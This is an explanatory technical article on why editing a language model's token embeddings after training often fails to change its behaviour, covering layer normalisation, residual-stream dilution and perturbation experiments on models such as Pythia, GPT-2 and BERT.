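# Why editing a language model's token embeddings after training often fails to change its behaviour

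## What is a token embedding, and what counts as editing one?

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the token embedding. The model stores the embeddings for its whole vocabulary in a table called the embedding matrix, and training sets these numbers together with all the model's other weights. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each.

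A post-hoc edit changes a model's embeddings after training and leaves every other weight as it was. Such edits are appealing because each row of the embedding table belongs to a readable piece of text, while the weights deeper in the model have no such labels. Someone who wants a model to forget a topic, or to stop associating nurses with women, can find the relevant rows by name. But these edits often do less than intended, and there is an informal argument that this is more or less unavoidable. Whether that argument is right depends on what the model does with an embedding after looking it up.

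### From prompt to prediction

Before the model processes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Common words usually get one token each, while a rarer word such as "Eiffel" may be split into two or three. The name "Eiffel Tower" therefore uses several rows of the embedding matrix instead of having its own, and the row for "Tower" is also used for every other tower.

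The model looks up the row for each token. Each position in the prompt then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position, while many newer models handle position inside the attention layers.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what follows as a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Attention moves information between positions, which is how the last position, at "in", can receive anything about the tower. The MLP layer is a small network that processes each position separately. Both layers compute something from the stream and add the result to it, rather than overwriting it.

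Most current models are pre-norm, meaning that each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size, and adds its output to the unnormalised original. The model normalises the stream once more after the last block. The unembedding matrix then turns the vector at the last position into a score for each possible next token, and ideally "Paris" scores highest.

Write e for the embedding at some position, and aₖ and mₖ for what the attention and MLP layers of block k add there. In a model with L blocks the stream ends up as

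x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

This is exact, and easy to misread. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, so the embedding is one term of 25 and looks like a minor ingredient. But the other 24 terms depend on embeddings too, because the layers that produced them started from the embeddings. If an edit adds a vector δ to e, the final stream changes by

Δx = δ + Δa₁ + Δm₁ + … + Δa_L + Δm_L

and nothing in the formula says whether the later terms cancel δ, ignore it or make it many times larger. Also, the prediction comes from the last position, whose own embedding belongs to "in". An edit to "Tower" contributes no δ there at all. It can reach the answer only if attention carries its effects across.

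The e term does have a direct path to the output that bypasses all the layers. Elhage and colleagues found that this path mostly helps predict common word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

The unembedding matrix also holds one vector per token, uₜ for token t. The token's score is the dot product of uₜ with the normalised final stream. In a model with tied embeddings, one table serves as both matrices, so uₜ and eₜ are the same vector. Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices account for over 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter model, the smallest in the Pythia research family, and about 9% in the 2.8-billion version. Small models therefore tend to tie their embeddings, while large ones tend not to. Qwen3 models are tied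 up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 as untied.

For anyone editing embeddings this matters a good deal. In a tied model, adding δ to a token's row also changes that token's score directly, at every position of every prompt, by the dot product of δ with the normalised final stream. That part of the change happens after the last layer, where nothing remains to absorb it. If someone edits the row for "Paris" in a tied model and the model stops answering "Paris", they may have changed only the output side. The shared table also seems to belong more to the output side in the first place. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied training run of the same 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-1B, after fitting the best linear map between the tables. The tied table had an average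 cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied run's unembedding matrix and 0.525 with its embedding matrix. (The two runs used different versions of the training data, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but the GPT-Neo and Pythia models gave the same ordering.)

### Why people expect edits to work

The hope goes back to 2013. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took the word vectors out of a small recurrent language model, an older design that reads one word at a time, and noticed that many relations between words appear as roughly constant offsets. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?" they computed

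y = x_b − x_a + x_c

and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to y. King − Man + Woman came out very close to Queen. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms the method got almost 40% right, where guessing gets a small fraction of a percent.

The word2vec models of the same year made this famous. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) removed the hidden layer to reduce the computation needed for training. Their skip-gram model, which predicts the words around a given word, correctly answered 55% of questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) found that the vector for Madrid − Spain + France is closest to the vector for Paris.

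These scores somewhat overstate how well the offsets work. The word2vec tests excluded the question's own words from the search. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) explains that if "scream" and "screaming" are already close neighbours, the method may then give the right answer whatever the offset is.

The bigger problem for the analogy with transformers is that a skip-gram model is little more than its vectors. The probability that one word appears near another depends on the dot product of two table entries, passed through a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. One could work out by hand how changing an entry would change the prediction. For such a model, it made sense to repair the vectors themselves, since they were what other people's software would use. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) did this by making gender-neutral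 words such as "nurse" equidistant from "he" and "she".

A transformer has dozens of layers between its embedding table and its output. Word arithmetic still partly works on hidden states, the vectors in the middle of the network. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested it on hidden states of Llama-2-7b and got 47% accuracy with the raw states and 80% after transforming them with the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. They suspect the raw states do badly because much of what they hold, such as spelling, is unrelated to meaning. Both figures come from a nearest-neighbour search, which measures where vectors lie. It doesn't test what the later layers do with a vector that has moved, which determines whether an edit works.

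### The argument against

The argument that post-hoc edits do little circulates informally, without a canonical statement or an author. It bundles together three claims.

- Normalisation removes the change. Every layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so a change in the size of the embedding, say, disappears before any layer can use it.
- The residual path and the later layers absorb what is left. The embedding is one term in a long sum, which dilutes the change, and later layers may add outputs that correct it.
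- The later layers are adapted to the original vectors. They trained alongside one particular table and cannot make proper use of an unfamiliar entry.

Any of these explanations could be true without the others, and they predict different results. If normalisation or absorption is the cause, the model should behave much as before, but if the layers are adapted to the old vectors, a new vector might just as easily produce nonsense. Together, the three can explain almost any disappointing result, so it is better to test them one at a time.

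The description of the embedding as "only an initial condition" goes with this argument, and two papers develop the comparison mathematically. *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (2019) treats the embeddings as the starting positions of particles and each layer as a step in time. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues use "initial condition" for the input vectors, which the layers then move around.

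This accurately describes a running model, since the lookup happens once and the layers do everything after it. But the word "only" doesn't follow, because many systems depend heavily on where they start. Geshkovski and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer with attention and normalisation but no MLP layers. Its particles quickly gather into a few clusters, which merge into a single point only much later. So some differences between starting points vanish early and others last a long time.

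The comparison with a thrown ball also fails because of how models are trained. The laws of motion don't depend on where the ball was thrown from, whereas training adjusted a language model's embeddings and layers together, on the same text. The embedding stays constant while the model runs, but it is learned, like any other weight. This is a reason to expect trouble from an arbitrary new vector. It is also a reason to think that the old vector holds information the layers rely on, in which case changing only that information could matter a lot.

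### Kinds of edit

"Changing the embeddings" covers operations with little in common beyond the table they act on.

- Rescaling multiplies a row by a number: e becomes c·e.
- A common shift adds the same vector to every row. The distances between tokens stay exactly as they were.
- Noise adds a random vector, a different one for each row.
- Averaging replaces a row with the mean of many rows, which wipes out most of what was particular to the token.
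- Swapping exchanges two rows, so that "Paris" enters the model as "Rome" and the other way round.
- Removing a direction subtracts one component and keeps the rest. For a direction d of length 1, e becomes e − (e·d)d.

A targeted edit changes an embedding along a direction picked by data or an optimisation procedure, usually by removing that direction. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, use this kind of edit to erase concepts such as Harry Potter from a model. They break the embeddings down into directions that small groups of tokens share, identify the directions associated with the concept, and subtract those from the embeddings of the concept's tokens, which make up at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. They also tried noise and averaging on the same tokens, and both lowered the model's accuracy on questions about the concept much less than subtracting the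 directions did. So a null result with noise is weak evidence of what editing a chosen direction would do.

An edit to the embedding matrix is permanent and affects every prompt that contains the token. An experimenter can instead alter the vectors of a single prompt as they enter the first layer. In an untied model, both methods have the same effect on that prompt, provided the experimenter alters every occurrence of the token. In a tied model the effects differ, because the permanent edit also changes the matrix used to compute the output scores. Single-prompt changes are useful for studying how a model works, but they can't show whether an edit has side effects on other text.

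Adding a row to the embedding matrix, instead of altering an existing one, is a borderline case of editing. *Concept Tokens* (2026) gives a model a new token and trains only that token's embedding, on texts that define a concept, with the rest of the model frozen. Asserting the token in a prompt then strengthens the behaviour it stands for, and negating it suppresses the behaviour. The frozen layers could use the new embedding without having been trained on it, though the embedding itself had been optimised to work with them.

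### Kinds of failure

People who edit facts in language models, mostly by changing MLP weights, have developed measures that also suit embedding edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) defines three. Success means the edited model gives the new answer the highest probability on the original prompt, generality means it does so on paraphrases, and locality means unrelated prompts keep their old answers. An edit can fall short on any of the three, and each kind of failure has different implications for the argument.

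In the simplest kind of failure, the edit changes nothing and the model still says "Paris". Whether an edit appears to fail this way depends on the measure. If an edit lowers the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 60%, a success rate based only on the top answer shows no effect, although the effect was large. When an experiment reports only top answers, readers can't tell a weak edit from one that did nothing.

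An edit may also do general damage instead of making the intended change. ROME, introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), inserts a fact by rewriting weights in one MLP layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used ROME to insert the claim that China is on the continent of Antarctica, and that one edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, fifty-fold. An edit placing Sri Lanka to the south of Australia left perplexity almost unchanged. Damage can also occur when an edit succeeds on every target prompt. In the 2022 experiments, fine-tuning GPT-J on new facts succeeded 100% of the time on the target prompts, but the model got nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. Such damage is evidence against the idea that a network absorbs any change made to it.

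Finally, the change may fail to carry over to other phrasings. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) calls generalisation "far from satisfactory" after years of work on editing. Suslik and colleagues describe models that can no longer produce an erased answer but can still pick it out of a multiple-choice list. Embedding edits have an additional problem, because a tokenizer often has separate tokens for "Paris" with a space in front, "Paris" without one and "paris" in lower case. Editing one token's row leaves the others unchanged, and a prompt about the capital of France may not contain any of these tokens.

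## Which changes to an embedding does layer normalisation remove?

Layer normalisation completely removes some changes to an embedding before any layer can use them, and the formulas show which ones. The argument against editing begins with the claim that normalisation removes the change, but it does so in far too few cases to support that argument.

### The two formulas

Take a vector x with n components. Layer normalisation first computes the mean and standard deviation of those components:

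μ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

σ = √( ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (xₙ − μ)²) / n + ε )

It then replaces each component with

LN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + βᵢ

Training sets the scale γ and the shift β, which are the same for every token. The constant ε, which is 0.00001 in GPT-2, prevents division by zero.

RMSNorm leaves out the mean:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / r, where r = √( (x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n + ε )

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm as an alternative to layer normalisation that takes less computation. They suspected that layer normalisation works because it fixes the size of a vector and that subtracting the mean adds little, so RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction. Their translation models did about as well without it. The Llama models use RMSNorm, while GPT-2 and Pythia use layer normalisation.

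Multiplying x by a positive number c and adding the same number b to every component changes xᵢ to c·xᵢ + b. The mean becomes cμ + b, so subtracting it cancels b and leaves c(xᵢ − μ). The standard deviation becomes cσ, so dividing by it cancels c if we ignore ε, and the output doesn't change. In RMSNorm, c cancels in the same way, but b does not.

Layer normalisation removes no other changes. If two vectors give the same output and no entry of γ is zero, then one centred vector is a positive multiple of the other, so the second vector is c times the first with the same constant added to every entry.

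The ε term keeps c from cancelling exactly. Multiplying x by c has the same effect as replacing ε with ε/c². If the components have a variance of 0.02, doubling the vector changes the normalised output in GPT-2 (before the shift β) by only about 0.02%. But shrinking the same vector to a hundredth of its size reduces the output to about 41% of its original value. The added constant b cancels exactly, whatever ε is.

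A vector with four components shows all this, with ε, γ and β left out:

| Vector | After layer normalisation | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 6) | (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60) | (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70) |
| Doubled: (2, 4, 6, 12) | (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60) | (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70) |
| Doubled, plus 5: (7, 9, 11, 17) | (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60) | (0.60, 0.77, 0.95, 1.46) |
| Last two swapped: (1, 2, 6, 3) | (−1.07, −0.53, 1.60, 0) | (0.28, 0.57, 1.70, 0.85) |

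Layer normalisation completely removes the effect of doubling the vector and adding 5, even though this edit moves the vector a distance of 16.4. Swapping the last two components moves it only 4.2, but that change remains after normalisation. The distance an edit moves an embedding is therefore a poor guide to how much it will affect the first layer.

Adding the constant b is different from shifting the whole table by adding the same vector to every embedding. Layer normalisation removes that shift only if all the vector's components are equal.

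### Two directions out of hundreds

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes layer normalisation as three steps. The operation removes the part of x that lies along **1**, the vector whose components are all 1, then rescales the rest to length 1 and multiplies it by √n. Every vector therefore ends up on a sphere of radius √n in the space perpendicular to **1**. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) describes how γ then stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid and β moves its centre.

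For a small edit, the derivative gives the change in the output. Write z for the normalised vector (x − μ**1**)/σ. Leaving out γ and ε, the derivative of layer normalisation is the matrix

J = (1/σ) · ( I − **11**ᵀ/n − zzᵀ/n )

and a small edit δ changes the output by Jδ. The identity matrix I passes δ through whole. The second term takes away the part of δ along **1**, and the third takes away the part along z, the direction in which the centred embedding already points. Everything at right angles to those two directions survives. For RMSNorm the derivative is (1/r) · ( I − xxᵀ/(n·r²) ), which removes only the direction of x itself. A matrix of this form appears in Zhang and Sennrich's analysis of how gradients behave in training.

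In GPT-2 small, n is 768, so 766 directions are left. A small edit in a random direction loses on average 2/768 of its squared length, or about 0.26%. Dividing by σ doesn't shrink the rest of the edit relative to the old embedding, because both are divided by the same number. If the surviving part of an edit is a tenth as long as the centred embedding before normalisation, it is still about a tenth as long afterwards.

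Layer normalisation therefore leaves most kinds of edit almost intact, including adding noise, averaging and swapping. When an edit removes one direction from an embedding, normalisation stretches what remains back to the standard length. If that direction held 10% of the centred embedding's squared length, the other components grow by about 5%.

The weights after layer normalisation can discard further changes. Molina points out that an attention head compares tokens through a low-rank matrix, so many directions make no difference to any given head. But other heads and the MLP layers respond to other directions, and what gets discarded this way depends on the learned weights, not on normalisation.

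Subtracting the mean matters less than the formula suggests, because hidden vectors usually have almost no component along **1** to remove. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the hidden vectors and **1**. Before normalisation, the angle averaged about 90 degrees in every model except GPT-2 XL, including two Llama models that never subtract a mean. An edit that adds a constant to an embedding would add a component along **1**. Layer normalisation would remove that component, but it would remain in a Llama model, where the model's own vectors have only a very small component in that direction.

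### Rescaling comes back after the first layer

*Layer Normalization* (2016), which introduced the method, states that rescaling a single input does not change the model's prediction. That is true of a network where each layer's output is passed on only through a normalisation, but not of a pre-norm transformer, where the residual stream itself keeps its length. Gupta and colleagues call layer normalisation irreversible because γ and β are fixed and cannot restore a mean and standard deviation that differ from vector to vector. This is true of the normalised copy that each layer receives, but the residual stream still contains the original mean and standard deviation.

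In GPT-2 the claim fails even earlier, because the model adds a position vector p to the embedding e before the first layer normalises it. Multiplying the embedding by c changes the sum to c·e + p, which is not a multiple of e + p, so normalisation doesn't remove the change. For example, if e = (1, 2, 3, 6) and p = (3, 0, 1, 0), the sum is (4, 2, 4, 6), which normalises to (0, −1.41, 0, 1.41). Doubling e makes the sum (5, 4, 7, 12), which normalises to (−0.65, −0.97, 0, 1.62).

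In models without a position vector, the first attention layer receives the same normalised vector as before the edit and produces the same output a₁. But the model then adds a₁ to the unnormalised embedding, giving c·e + a₁. Suppose that e has length 4 and that a₁ has length 3 and is at right angles to it. Before the edit, their sum points 37 degrees away from e. After doubling e, it points only 21 degrees away. Changing the length of e has therefore rotated the sum by 16 degrees, and the next normalisation doesn't remove this rotation. The layers compute their outputs from normalised copies, so those outputs don't grow to match the longer embedding. The embedding therefore makes up a larger share of the sum, though how much of this effect remains at the end depends on the size of all the later outputs.

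By contrast, a constant b added to every component of an embedding stays in the residual stream. Every later layer normalisation subtracts it, so no layer receives it. In an untied model with layer normalisation, the edit therefore has no effect, whatever its size. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026), a study of weight changes that leave a network's outputs constant, gives shifts of this kind as an example. Layer normalisation removes only one direction out of 768 in this way, and RMSNorm removes none. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so the edit can still change its output. Adding b to every component of a token's row changes that token's score by b times the sum of the components of the final normalised vector, and that sum need not be zero because of γ and β.

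Normalisation can also spread an edit instead of removing it. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, consider a residual stream made up of several parts, such as one for a token's position and one for its identity. Normalisation divides their sum by a single number. An attention head that looks only for the position part therefore gets

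x_position / |x_position + x_identity|

and if someone lengthens the identity part, the position signal becomes weaker, even though nobody edited it. The interference disappears only if each part has a constant length and the parts are at right angles to each other.

Menary and colleagues tested how much this might matter on models they had trained to do addition. Perturbing the vectors' lengths by up to about 10% made attention switch to a different token in only about 1% of cases. The researchers expect a fully trained model to handle the interference on familiar inputs but to have more trouble with unexpected combinations. An edited embedding might well count as an unexpected combination, but their experiment did not include any edited embeddings.

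### Rotating and rescaling vectors in Pythia

According to the formulas, a rotation should have a larger effect than a rescaling of the same size, but the rescaling should still have some effect. Vardhan and Teja tested a version of this prediction in a February 2026 preprint, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*. They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, a trained model with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 components.

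To compare rescaling and rotation fairly, the researchers moved each vector the same distance with both. Rescaling made the vector longer or shorter at random, and rotation turned it towards a random perpendicular direction without changing its length. Vectors in the layers they disturbed typically had lengths of 15 to 25. For a vector of length 20, a displacement of 1 means a 5% change in length or a turn of about 3 degrees, and a displacement of 5 means a 25% change or a turn of about 14 degrees.

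On 281 sentences from Wikipedia articles, the undisturbed model had a loss of 4.107 (loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token). At a displacement of 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.368 and rescaling by 0.009, a ratio of about 43. The ratio fell as the displacement grew. At 5, the increases were 3.757 and 0.700, and at 20 they were 7.750 and 5.433. The comparison at 20 is much less meaningful, because the total loss under rotation is higher than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which is about 10.8.

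The grammar test gave the opposite result. Vardhan and Teja used 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", and counted how often the model gave the correct one a higher probability. Without any displacement, it did so 89.5% of the time. At a displacement of 5, rescaling lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and rotation by only 1.6. At 10, rescaling lowered accuracy to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Rescaling could not have had this effect if normalisation made length irrelevant.

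Their explanation is that a vector's length carries information about the word's place in the sentence structure. They found that words deeper in the grammatical tree have longer vectors, and that rescaling destroys most of this relationship. But the correlation was only 0.142 before rescaling, which accounts for about 2% of the variance, so this seems unlikely to be the full explanation.

They then tried to repair the damage. They ran the model undisturbed, saved the outputs of its attention layers, and inserted these into the disturbed run. This recovered 28.4% of the loss caused by rotation and 15.2% of the loss caused by rescaling. Doing the same with the outputs of the normalisation layers recovered 13.7% of the loss for rotation and 29.9% for rescaling.

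Restoring the normalisation layers' outputs in the disturbed run repaired some of the damage from rescaling. If the layers had removed the rescaling, those outputs would already have been correct. The most effective repair for each kind of damage still left around 70% of it. Vardhan and Teja think the remaining damage probably flows through the MLP layers and the residual connections, which they did not repair.

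They also measured how far the disturbed vectors were from the undisturbed ones at each depth, for a displacement of 5:

| Layer | Distance after rotation | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (first disturbed) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 7.0 |
| 12 | 23.1 | 9.7 |
| 15 (last disturbed) | 35.9 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 78.4 | 26.2 |
| 23 (final) | 123.8 | 38.9 |

The experimenters disturbed the vectors again at every layer from 8 to 15, so the distances in the upper part of the table reflect repeated disturbances. Eight independent displacements of 5 would add up to about 14 if the model neither amplified nor corrected them. At layer 15, the distance is near 14 for rescaling and far above it for rotation. Both distances roughly tripled after layer 15, even though the disturbances had stopped. The errors didn't necessarily triple relative to the vectors, because the residual stream itself gets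 longer with depth, as *Re-Introducing LayerNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes.

Vardhan and Teja disturbed layers 8 to 15, repeatedly and at every position in the text, rather than editing embeddings. An embedding edit changes the stream once, before the first layer, at the positions of a few tokens, and the whole network then responds. Vardhan and Teja warn that early layers may behave differently. Their rotations were also random, so the figures provide little evidence about turning a vector in a direction that the model uses for something in particular.

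The results also depend on the model. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap in loss between rotation and rescaling was even wider. OPT-1.3B, another model with layer normalisation, also showed the gap, but the attention repair helped more with rescaling (34.4%) than with rotation (27.0%). In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, the main result was reversed, and rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at small displacements.

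Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalisation is responsible. It may be, but the formulas don't explain why, since RMSNorm cancels a rescaling just as layer normalisation does. TinyLlama also differs from Pythia in other parts of its design and in its training data, and it is only one model. The Pythia figures are probably not much of a guide to editing Llama-type models.

### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

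If normalisation makes embedding edits weak, the same edits should be much stronger in a model that runs without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained all four sizes of GPT-2 to run without the relevant part of layer normalisation.

Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation σ, which the model computes separately for each vector, with a fixed number close to its average. The retrained models still subtract the mean and apply γ and β, but those steps are linear and can be merged into neighbouring weights. The models no longer rescale every vector to the same length. Removing this rescaling everywhere at once ruined the models beyond repair, so the researchers removed it from one normalisation at a time, trained the model a little after each removal, and added a penalty that kept vector lengths similar across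 positions.

For comparison they trained control models for the same number of steps with normalisation left in. The losses on held-out web text were close:

| GPT-2 size | Control | Without normalisation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

More training did not close the gap, so normalisation does seem to contribute something, though not much by this measure.

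The retrained models, which use a fixed divisor, are overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Part of the reason is that certain neurons in the original model's last MLP layer control its confidence through normalisation. They add a long vector in a direction that has almost no effect on the scores of individual tokens. The final normalisation then divides everything by a larger number, which moves all the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain without changing the ranking. With a fixed divisor, the same neurons have no effect. So even a change that mostly adds length can affect the output through normalisation.

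A second comparison supports this. Baroni and colleagues estimated each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's score in the original GPT-2 small, once with the final divisor held fixed and once with it recomputed after removing the head's contribution. On average, the two estimates differed by about half the size of the effect. So when one term in the residual stream changes, much of the consequence can come from the rescaling of all the other terms.

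The XL model without normalisation also had an average loss of 130 on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, compared with 2.4 for the original model. Three of the 10,000 samples caused this. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations that were absent from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on single tokens reached the millions. Normalisation limits the length of the vectors a layer receives, however strange the input, so it may well limit the damage from extreme edits too, without removing the edits themselves.

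A direct test would apply the same embedding edit to a retrained model and to its control. It would have to change only the input vectors, because GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output. The formulas suggest that small amounts of noise should have roughly similar effects in both models, because normalisation removes only a tiny part of the noise. Doubling an embedding should matter more without normalisation, since the first layer then receives the extra length as well. Adding a constant should do nothing in either model, because both still subtract the mean. If noise or swapped tokens affected the two models very differently, that would be good evidence that the informal argument is right and that this analysis is missing something.

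Baroni and colleagues came closest to testing an embedding edit in an experiment with 480 prompts about people's names. They took the residual stream entering each block of GPT-2 small and replaced it, one position at a time, with the stream from a prompt that had the names in a different order. At the first block, this amounts to swapping token embeddings within a single prompt. They wanted to know whether a shortcut based on derivatives would predict the swap's effect more accurately without normalisation, which was the most suspected cause of the shortcut's errors. They did not test whether the effect itself was larger without normalisation. The shortcut was no more accurate in the model without normalisation, and they concluded that its errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the network. This is at least a hint that attention and the MLP layers affect a model's response to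 a changed vector more than normalisation does. Baroni and colleagues did not rescale, add noise to or otherwise edit the embedding matrix of any of these models, and nobody else seems to have published such a test.

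## Do the residual path and later layers absorb the rest?

Normalisation lets nearly all of a typical edit through, so the argument against editing depends on its second claim, that dilution and correction by later layers absorb the change. Dilution does occur, but it affects only one of the ways an edit travels through the network. Whether later layers correct an edit depends on the trained weights, and measurements only partly support the idea that they do.

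### Two routes through the network

When someone adds δ to an embedding, the residual path carries δ directly and unchanged to the last layer. δ also acts indirectly by changing the layers' outputs, which later layers then read. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that components can communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream.

For a small edit, derivatives separate the two routes. Let Rₖ be the matrix that gives the change in layer k's output for a small change in the stream it reads. A disturbance d that passes layer k becomes d + Rₖd, so after n layers

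Δx = (I + Rₙ) … (I + R₂)(I + R₁) δ

The first term of the expansion is δ alone, which is the direct route. Every other term passes through at least one layer. GPT-2 small has 24 layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, so there are 2²⁴ terms, or about 16.8 million. Even if most of these terms are tiny, their sum is not necessarily small.

Suppose each of the 24 layers responds to a disturbance with a change one tenth as long as the disturbance. If every response points the same way as the disturbance, the disturbance grows almost tenfold (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8). If every response points the opposite way, only 8% of it remains, and if every response is at right angles to it, it grows by 13%. The architecture allows all of these outcomes, and the trained weights determine which one occurs.

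### Dilution

Suppose an embedding has length 1 and an edit of length 0.3 is at right angles to it. If the model adds no position vector, the edit turns the first layer's input by about 17 degrees. If the residual stream has length 10 by the end and the edit is at right angles to that too, the edit turns the final stream by less than 2 degrees through the direct route.

Real models can dilute an edit more than this. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the average length of the stream in LLaMA-3.2-1B grows roughly a hundredfold, from 9.26 to 941.86. With that much growth, the same edit would change the final stream's direction by less than a fifth of a degree.

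But dilution can't explain why edits fail, because it affects ordinary words just as much. Suppose the embeddings for "France" and "Italy" both have length 1 and are at right angles. Replacing one with the other turns a final stream of length 10 by only 8 degrees on the direct route, and a stream of length 100 by less than 1 degree. Models still give different capitals for France and Italy, even when the prompt ends with another word, so that the direct route can't reach the answer. The early layers respond to the difference while it is still a large part of the stream, and they produce outputs that depend on it. An edit can affect the answer by the same indirect route.

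### How disturbances change with depth

Some methods rely on later layers amplifying a change to the embeddings rather than absorbing it. *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation* (2026) adds noise to the embeddings of newly generated tokens to make Arabic educational stories more varied. The paper gives amplification by every later layer as a reason for this design, not as a measured result.

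Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, measured how small changes spread through a model. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions, in a version fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In each of 500 reviews, they replaced single tokens with their nearest neighbours in the embedding matrix and kept the five replacements that shifted the embeddings least. Most of these involved punctuation marks or numbers. Even so, the difference between the original and altered reviews mostly grew from layer to layer and shrank only at the last one, which they attributed to the fine-tuning.

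Unlike most current models, BERT normalises after the residual addition, so its vectors can't keep getting longer (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*). The growing difference is therefore probably not just a side effect of longer vectors. But BERT also has no unnormalised path from the embedding to the output, so the result may not hold for pre-norm models. In both designs, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the residual connection and normalisation around an MLP layer partly cancel the layer's effect on how much each token contributes to the result.

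Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) report the closest measurement for pre-norm models in *Chaos in reason*. They made tiny random changes to one token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the size of the disturbance was proportional to the size of the original change, so the network did not correct larger changes more strongly than smaller ones.

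Jaca and colleagues also computed derivatives for each component. On average, the MLP layers amplify a random disturbance, except in the first few layers. In attention, editing a token changes both what other positions receive from it and how much they attend to it. They attribute the input-dependent amplification to the change in how much other positions attend to the token. Normalisation counteracts the growth. The residual path also has a steadying effect, but it lets disturbances persist because it carries them past each layer intact.

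After a small random change to the prompt's embeddings, the model usually produced the same tokens as before for a while, and the hidden states sometimes even moved closer together. Then it chose a different token, and the two texts quickly diverged. About a tenth of the cases followed other patterns. Checking only the next token would have missed this delayed effect. The sensitivity is not much use for editing, though, because it doesn't let an editor control how the text changes.

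Guda (2026) also found delays when disrupting chosen directions inside 18 models (*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*). Disrupting the directions most closely tied to the current prediction changed the output immediately, while disrupting the next group changed it only several tokens later.

### Cancelled in one direction, growing in others

Later layers sometimes counteract a change. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences and added a vector for a concept such as "origami" to the residual stream at one sentence's tokens. The part of the disturbance that lay along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially over the following layers. Dilution can't explain this, because it lengthens the stream vector without changing δ. The later layers must have added outputs that pointed the other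 way.

But the change still affected the answer. When Hahami and colleagues asked the model which sentence they had altered, it was right up to 88% of the time for changes made at layer 2, against 10% for guessing. In a version with five sentences, all 32 heads in the layer right after the change increased their attention from the final position most towards the altered sentence. The correct answer then built up gradually in the final position's residual stream, where predictions read off early were 28% accurate at layer 4 and 72% accurate at layer 20.

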